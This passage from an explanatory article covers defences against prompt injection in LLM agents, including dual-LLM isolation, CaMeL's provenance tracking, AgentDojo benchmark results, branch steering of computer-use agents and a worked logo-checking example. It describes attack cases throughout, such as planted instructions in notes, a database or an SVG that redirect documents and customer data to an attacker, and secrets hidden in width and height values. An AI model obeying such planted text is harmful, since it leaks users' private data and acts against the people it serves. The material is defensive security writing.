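| Plan, then execute | The model settles which tools to call before it reads outside data | Change the content that goes into those calls |
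| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and another step combines the answers | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the data, and a model with tools plans the work without seeing it | Falsify the values that the plan uses |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls tools and reading models | Falsify the values that the program uses |
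| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the removal |

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to a manager. With a fixed plan, the assistant commits to two calls, one that reads the calendar and one that sends an e-mail to the manager's address. A hostile calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the recipient, but it can change the text of the e-mail.

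A fixed list of tools offers little protection if the tools are too general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a file assistant that commits to using only tools for finding and moving files. An injected instruction could still make it use those tools to find confidential files and move them to a public network drive.

The dual LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023, separates reading from acting:

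1. The user's request goes to a privileged model, which can use tools but never sees outside content.
2. The privileged model asks a quarantined model, which has no tools, to extract or summarise something from an e-mail.
3. Ordinary software stores the answer under a name, such as `$summary`.
4. The privileged model refers to the answer by that name, for example in an instruction to display `$summary` to the user.
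5. The software inserts the stored text only when it carries out the instruction.

An e-mail can still take over the quarantined model, much as a script can run in a sandboxed frame that has no access to the surrounding page. But the quarantined model can only return text, and the privileged model never reads that text. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an injection in this design cannot add a tool call, though it can still cause a wrong answer.

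### How CaMeL checks where a value came from

One wrong answer can be enough for a theft. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the problem with an example from the researchers who built CaMeL, Debenedetti and colleagues. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's title are in the meeting notes. The plan might look like this:

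```
notes    = read_notes("last meeting")
address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", notes)
title    = ask_reader("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

If an attacker has added an instruction to the notes, the quarantined reader may return the attacker's address. The agent then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

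CaMeL, which appeared in 2025, combines a fixed plan with checks on the data. The privileged model writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter runs it. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. A value calculated from other values takes on their restrictions. In simplified form, if the plan calculates y from x₁ to xₙ, then

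sources(y) = sources(x₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(xₙ)

readers(y) = readers(x₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(xₙ).

The address in the example came from the notes, so CaMeL trusts it no more than it trusts the notes. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy for that tool. An e-mail policy might allow messages only to known contacts and otherwise ask the user. Rewording the attack does not help, because the interpreter does not try to recognise attacks in the text. The check also addresses the confused-deputy problem, because it takes into account who supplied the address before the program uses the user's authority.

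The tracking has to cover an agent's choices as well as the values it handles. If an agent sends one message when a bank balance is high and a different one when it is low, the message reveals something about the balance without containing the number. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some dependencies of this kind, and that retrying a plan after a failed check can also leak information. They built a small programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that its interpreter tracks such flows. The guarantee still depends on developers labelling data sources correctly and putting checks on the sensitive tools.

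### What the AgentDojo tests found

AgentDojo is a benchmark that simulates office work, Slack, banking and travel booking. It has 97 ordinary tasks, which testers run with and without injected instructions to measure usefulness and security.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided each task among several agents and compared unprotected agents with agents that each ran CaMeL. They tested five models on 949 combinations of a task and an attack. CaMeL reduced the average rate of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. The rate fell most for the older GPT-4.1, from 36.1% to 0.5%, while for Claude Fable 5 it fell from 1.5% to zero.

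GPT-5.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack even without CaMeL. This weakens the case for a defence with high overhead, but AgentDojo's attacks do not adapt to the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues also point out that a large competition found successful attacks on every leading model it tested. A fixed plan also limits attacks that are not in any benchmark.

Estimates of how many tasks CaMeL can complete vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to that of other defences, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, a competing system. SecureClaw's developers ran that comparison and had to adapt CaMeL to their test, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

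Garby and colleagues tested the effect of the policies more directly by running CaMeL with its checks on and off. They ran each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times, and also tested RANDORI, an agent written in their own language. The table gives the results for two of their models. Some CaMeL runs with attacks did not finish, so those totals differ.

| System | Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
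|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL without policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL with policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| RANDORI | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| RANDORI | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

The policies stopped the last few attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. Most of the protection came from fixing the plan in advance. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task and an attack, the attack needed a tool or a file that the plan would never use, so it failed without any check on the data. Only the other 47 pairings tested the policies.

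RANDORI completed more tasks because its planning model can approve a particular use of untrusted data in advance. If a user asks it to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50, the planning model can allow those details to go to the payment tool. With MiMo-v2.5, RANDORI completed 31 tasks with these advance approvals and 26 without them. It also tests its plan in a simulated environment, where it can correct mistakes before it reads any real data.

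In both successful attacks on RANDORI, the user asked the agent to pay a bill according to the instructions in a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Tracking could show that the payment details came from the file, but the user had asked the agent to use them. CaMeL's developers encountered the same case and excluded it from the threats their system addresses.

An attacker can also control which action an agent takes even when its plan is fixed in advance. When a user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the planning model sometimes wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents determined which tool ran. Two attacks succeeded this way while CaMeL's policies were off.

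### Agents that delegate, and agents that use a screen

Splitting work among agents can undo the protection if one agent's data becomes another agent's instructions. Peters-Gill et al. had three CaMeL agents summarise job applications from a database and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An instruction planted in the database did not affect the agent that read it or the agent that coordinated the work. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent then wrote a plan that included e-mailing the applicants' details to an outside address.

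As in mutation XSS, the text became dangerous only when a second program interpreted it. The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and outside data. The receiving agent's planner reads the instruction, which must not depend on any tool's output. The outside data is sent separately with its tags. No attack succeeded in the 949 tests of each model.

In the same researchers' tests on industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate data channel lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. Most failures occurred because the planner had to complete its plan before it saw the data. Unlike an ordinary agent, a CaMeL agent can't add a step when a search returns something unexpected,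 and can only take a branch that its plan already contains.

This restriction matters more for agents that control a computer through its screen, because they rarely know in advance what the screen will show. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write out many possible situations beforehand. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five in AgentDojo. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 109 of the automatically graded tasks without isolation. With isolation, it solved 28% of those at the first attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts. An agent could achieve the higher rate in practice only if something could recognise which attempt succeeded.

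Foerster and colleagues report that their version of CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. An equivalent version of Fides, a Microsoft system that calls the planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

An agent that misreads the screen can still follow the wrong branch of its plan. If the plan includes closing a cookie notice, an advertisement that imitates one may get the agent to click it. The researchers call this branch steering, and their attacks got past both of the checks they tried. A policy on clicks does little to help because the same click can close a notice or open a hostile site, depending on what is under the pointer. COBRA, the system in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), instead checks the web requests and MCP calls that result from the agent's actions. It can distinguish operations on the same website,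 but it cannot yet judge free-form text or detect a harmful effect behind a valid request.

### Splitting up an agent that checks logos

Suppose a company's partners upload their logos as SVG files for display on its website, and an agent checks the files. The same agent does other office work, so it can also read customer records, publish pages and send e-mails.

A partner, or someone who has broken into a partner's account, could hide an instruction in the SVG's description for the agent to look up customers and e-mail their details to an outside address. The agent has all three parts of the trifecta. Such an instruction could also make the agent publish a false announcement, which would not require any private data.

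The company can divide the work like this:

1. An upload program replaces the file's name with a number and converts the SVG to a PNG in a separate process without network access.
2. A quarantined model, the reader, examines the SVG and answers a fixed question about whether it shows the partner's logo.
3. Ordinary code checks that the answer has exactly the permitted fields and values, and treats anything else as a refusal.
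4. A publishing program puts an accepted PNG in the space reserved for that partner. It then sends one of two prewritten e-mails to the address in the partner's account.

For a picture of the size used earlier, the reader's whole answer would be:

```
{ "width": 120, "height": 80, "acceptable": "yes" }
```

The table shows how the split changes each part's authority. The office agent is the original agent without the job of checking logos.

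| Ability | Original agent | Reader | Publishing program | Office agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the text in the SVG | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Read customer records | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Publish pages | Any page | No | One picture in the partner's space | Any page |
| Send e-mails | Any text to anyone | No | Two fixed messages to the partner | Any text to anyone |

If width and height can each be a whole number from 1 to 4,000, the reader has 4,000 × 4,000 × 2, or 32 million, possible answers. The publishing program responds to each by either accepting or refusing the logo. The developer can therefore check every possible result, which nobody can do for the sentences a stranger might write.

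The narrow format would not protect secrets if the reader had access to them. A six-digit login code has only a million possible values, so a misled reader could encode one in the width and height it returns. For this reason, the company gives the reader no customer records. The company can restrict the output further by having ordinary code measure the picture, so the reader returns only "yes" or "no".

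The split fails if the office agent reads an error log that quotes the SVG, because the hidden sentence then reaches a model with full authority. Customer records may also contain comments that strangers typed, and the split doesn't protect the office agent from these because it only covers logos. The company has to handle those comments the same way it handles logos or reduce what the office agent can do.

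### False answers in the permitted format

A malicious logo can still cause the reader to answer "yes". The website might then show an obscene picture or a competitor's logo, even though every program worked as designed.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this kind of error in several of their examples. If one model checks each file for an invoice, a malicious file can at most be wrongly marked as an invoice, and the attacker could get the same result with a real invoice. In a system that ranks job applicants, an instruction hidden in a CV can raise that applicant's score but cannot lower anyone else's, because a separate model reads each CV.

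Their argument about invoices does not fully apply to the logos, since a check that worked properly would reject an obscene picture. The company can make deception harder by giving the reader only the PNG, though any words in the picture would remain. It can also show new logos to an employee before they go live. A wrong "yes" does limited harm here, because the company can take the picture down. If "yes" released a payment instead, the same narrow format would give far too little protection, and the company would need to compare the invoice with its own orders.

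### Who writes the policies?

CaMeL's protection depends on correct policies. If a policy trusts every address in an employee's contacts, an attacker may only need to get an address onto that list. If it rejects every new address, the agent cannot write to a new customer. Each tool in CaMeL has its own policy. Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools may end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules, and they recommend keeping shared rules in one place, where staff can test and review them.

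Willison doubts that ordinary users can write such policies and hopes for good defaults. The logo checker needs only a few simple rules because its task is narrow, but for a general assistant, somebody would have to decide in advance which combinations of data, tools and recipients are acceptable. Some requests have no safe policy, such as an instruction to do whatever a stranger's document says.

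### When a person has to approve

Systems often ask the user to approve difficult cases. This works best when approvals are rare and the user can judge what the agent is about to do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a file assistant whose users would have to approve many commands they did not understand, and an attacker could make a harmful command look innocent. A drafted e-mail is easier to check, but it may contain private data in invisible characters. An agent that needs approval to download a software package can still write code that leads the developer to download it later.

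Frequent approval requests make people careless. CaMeL's developers acknowledge user fatigue, and Willison observes that it affects even cautious people. The security researcher Troy Hunt, for example, fell for a phishing message while tired from jet lag. Tallam and Miller propose three levels of approval to reduce the number of requests. The agent could read non-sensitive data without asking, but would need a quick confirmation for some changes to the user's own files and stronger approval for payments, e-mails and other actions that are hard to reverse.

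Some products are starting to ask users to approve fewer steps. Willison reports that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for several subscription plans in Claude Code, its programming tool. Users who are interrupted less can give more attention to the remaining requests, but the agent's other limits then matter more.

In the logo example, the original agent might have asked for approval before every search, e-mail and page. After the split, an employee only has to check each new logo as it will appear on the website. The approval screen should show the PNG and the partner's name from the company's database, not the reader's description, because a logo that misled the reader could also have influenced its description.
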